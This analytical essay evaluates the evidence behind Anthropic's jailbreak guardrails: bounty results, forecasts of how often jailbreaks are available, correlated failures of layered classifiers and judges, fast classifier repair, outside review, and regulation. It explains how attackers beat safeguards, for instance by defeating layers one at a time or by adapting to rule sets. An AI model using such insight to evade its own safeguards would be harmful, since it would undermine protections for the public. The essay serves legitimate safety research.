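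Anthropic also inferred that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. On average, the successful answers were less detailed than the unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions and slightly more detailed on the eighth. But participants moved on to the next question as soon as an answer passed, so the missing detail may reflect when they stopped, as Anthropic acknowledged. A separate internal study of one jailbreak also found that the jailbreak reduced the model's usefulness.

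The demo had tested older classifiers. The new ones were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer legitimate requests, so they could have been easier to break. To compare the old and new classifiers, the company replayed successful attacks recorded during earlier bounty testing. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, while a previous system that had survived thousands of hours of red teaming blocked 93.1%. This is good evidence of how the new system handles those attacks, but the attackers weren't trying to beat the new classifiers.

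From all this, Anthropic concluded that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The public version of the report does not derive that figure from the test results. The figure depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly Anthropic fixes them. If Anthropic takes ten days to find and fix each one, staying within one day in ten allows only one new jailbreak every 100 days. The demo could not show how many people would search for jailbreaks after the release or how many would publish what they found.

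The forecast also matters less if an attacker can get everything they need in one day. Anthropic expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026, describing its guardrails as "so strong that many users have complained". Such complaints are weak evidence of safety, because models that refuse more are not reliably safer.

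Red teaming a guardrail also provides no evidence about traffic that never passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on Anthropic's models, to which about 50,000 people had access. The example safety case includes a separate claim that the guardrails will stay in place. The developer's commitments and the lack of any outsider likely to remove the guardrails support that claim, but the gap at Anthropic occurred without an outsider removing them.

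### When layers fail together

Developers often cite defense in depth, meaning that an attack has to get past several guardrails. If two layers each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through both. If the same attacks defeat both layers, one in 100 gets through, so the second layer adds nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

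*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a formula for cases between these extremes. If the layers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two layers each stop 99% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, about one attack in 920 gets through both, 11 times as many as if the layers failed independently.

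*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guardrail layers fail together when they screen the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that should have been blocked, such as harmful commands. If their errors were independent, both judges would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. At that correlation, two layers that each stop 99% of attacks would let through about one in 230.

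A judge paired with a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules did much better. Separately they missed 10.5% and 13.4% of harmful actions, and together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. This suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different kind of guardrail than from adding another AI judge. Improving one layer may also do nothing for the combined system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught no harmful action that groups of three judges had let through.

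Yang did not test attackers who adapt, and warns that someone who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an area it was not built for. Layers that fail independently on ordinary errors may therefore fail together when someone looks for an attack that beats both.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* did use adaptive attacks, though on small open models. The researchers attacked each of six layers separately and used the results to predict how often attacks would succeed against all six combined. They predicted success on 47% of the harmful requests, but the combined layers failed on 57%. The best single layer had failed on 65%, so adding the other five lowered the failure rate by only eight percentage points. None of the four pairs they tested did better than the stronger layer in the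 pair did alone. Much of the overlap in the layers' failures arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defense, and adding more layers of the same kinds does little to block those requests.

Independence also helps less when attackers can tell which layer stopped them. If one attempt in 100 beats each layer, an attacker who can't tell needs about 10,000 attempts on average to beat both. An attacker who can beat the first layer, keep that solution, and then work on the second needs only about 200. The paper cites earlier work in which attackers defeated a set of guardrails one stage at a time.

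There is little public evidence that the layers of commercial guardrails fail independently. Anthropic's 2025 report lists refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and a bounty as layers without reporting how often they fail on the same attacks. Account checks and bans are plausibly more independent of the classifiers because they rely on different information, such as a user's identity and history. But a developer that multiplies the layers' failure rates needs to measure how independent the layers are, preferably with attackers who target the whole system.

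### Fast repair

Developers also argue that they can make up for incomplete testing by quickly fixing the weaknesses it missed. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming. It split them by date, had language models generate variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and another hour or two to evaluate, though releasing it could take days. The repair also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

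The experiment shows that a repair can stop attacks that nobody has reported yet. But the later attackers had never faced the retrained classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would have needed to get around it. Anthropic expects some new attacks to require a different kind of defense, which could take weeks or months to build.

The obvious objection is that this is penetrate and patch again, which the 1972 panel rejected because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw.

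Still, developers have two advantages over the Air Force. They can update a model hosted on their own servers for every user at once. They also don't need to find every flaw if an attacker needs long-term access, because cutting off that access partway through may be enough to stop the attack.

A repair can also remove the cause of a flaw. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak found by government testers. The company redesigned its guardrails to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one method. This is closer to what the panel wanted, though the new guardrails still depended on classifiers too large to analyze completely.

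The strategy fails if the developer never learns about the jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that an attacker would find one long before bounty hunters and other researchers did. That is plausible for a novice, but much less so for an intelligence service that employs its own specialists. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets a goal for better internal testing, Anthropic concedes that it may one day face attackers more sophisticated than its red teaming can simulate. Monitoring can also miss a developer's own mistakes, and a promise to respond within a month is of little use if a gap goes unnoticed for eleven months.

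Repair works best when the harm takes longer to carry out than detection and repair together, or when victims can recover from it. Someone who needs months of advice to produce a pathogen may lose access before finishing. Banks can often refund the victims of a fraud that runs for a few days before the developer blocks it.

An attacker may need only one session to get an exploit, and improving the classifier afterward does not remove the code from their computer. The best remaining hope is that the software company fixes the flaw before the attacker uses it. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem. A developer also cannot repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

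### Who judges the evidence

The developer knows its guardrails best, but it also has the most to gain from a finding that they are adequate. Anthropic aimed to have "world-class internal red-teaming" by January 2027. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal early, after comparing an automated system with its bounties on the same eight questions. The comparison may well have been sound, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself.

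Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and urged it to do so next time.

Paid contractors have less at stake in a release than employees do, but they may want another contract. Clymer and colleagues recommend making sure that contractors own no shares in the developer and paying them a bonus for getting past the guardrails. This gives them a good reason to try hard, but it doesn't determine who judges whether they succeeded. In Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic made that judgment.

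Government institutes don't rely on developers for income, and some have had far better access than a contractor usually gets. By September 2025, Anthropic had given CAISI and AISI unguarded models, details of its guardrails' design, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. But these arrangements are voluntary, so the institutes can continue only if the developer cooperates.

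The institutes have also been wary of certifying models. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI did not intend its tests to label models "safe" or "unsafe" and would keep its methods confidential. Developers can still use a favorable opinion as certification, as Anthropic did when it cited CAISI's researchers on the return of Fable 5. Because the methods are confidential, the public has to trust both the institute's judgment and the developer's account of it.

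After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials could test both the model and its guardrails before a broad release, with staff support and computing power from Anthropic. The company also promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks and to share its fixes for independent testing. It did not promise to delay a release until the testers were satisfied.

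Wider access also creates security problems, because outsiders could leak a model or its known weaknesses. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to work out how to manage these risks. Google supported the project, so industry helped fund even the work on rules for independent testing.

### What the law requires

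The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. It does not specify how long the testing must last or how many attacks a model must withstand. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including any role outside evaluators played, but it lets developers choose the tests.

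Much of the more detailed advice is voluntary. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* describes itself as voluntary. A developer can therefore meet a legal duty to test without showing that its guardrails meet any particular definition of adequacy.

### The charge of security theater

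*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed industry exercises and research papers on red teaming. It found wide differences in purpose, what people tested, who did the testing, and what happened afterwards. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

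One response is to make the tests more realistic. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, urged the US government to recommend that red teams include subject experts, learn the common ways to get past guardrails, and test models in realistic settings. IAPS (2024), a think tank, emphasized outside scrutiny and adequate funding for auditors. It thought official guidelines should specify what an evaluation should achieve and leave the methods open. On that view, it matters little that "red teaming" covers many different activities, as long as each developer explains what its tests are supposed to establish.

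Feffer and colleagues' criticism applies well to a developer that reports thousands of hours of testing but never says what result would have stopped the release. It applies less well to a written safety case. Anthropic's forecast of one day in five to ten may be poorly supported, but outsiders can check it by counting the days on which public jailbreaks work. One of the jailbreaks uncovered by government testing of Anthropic's classifiers also led the company to redesign its guardrails, so that testing was not just for show.
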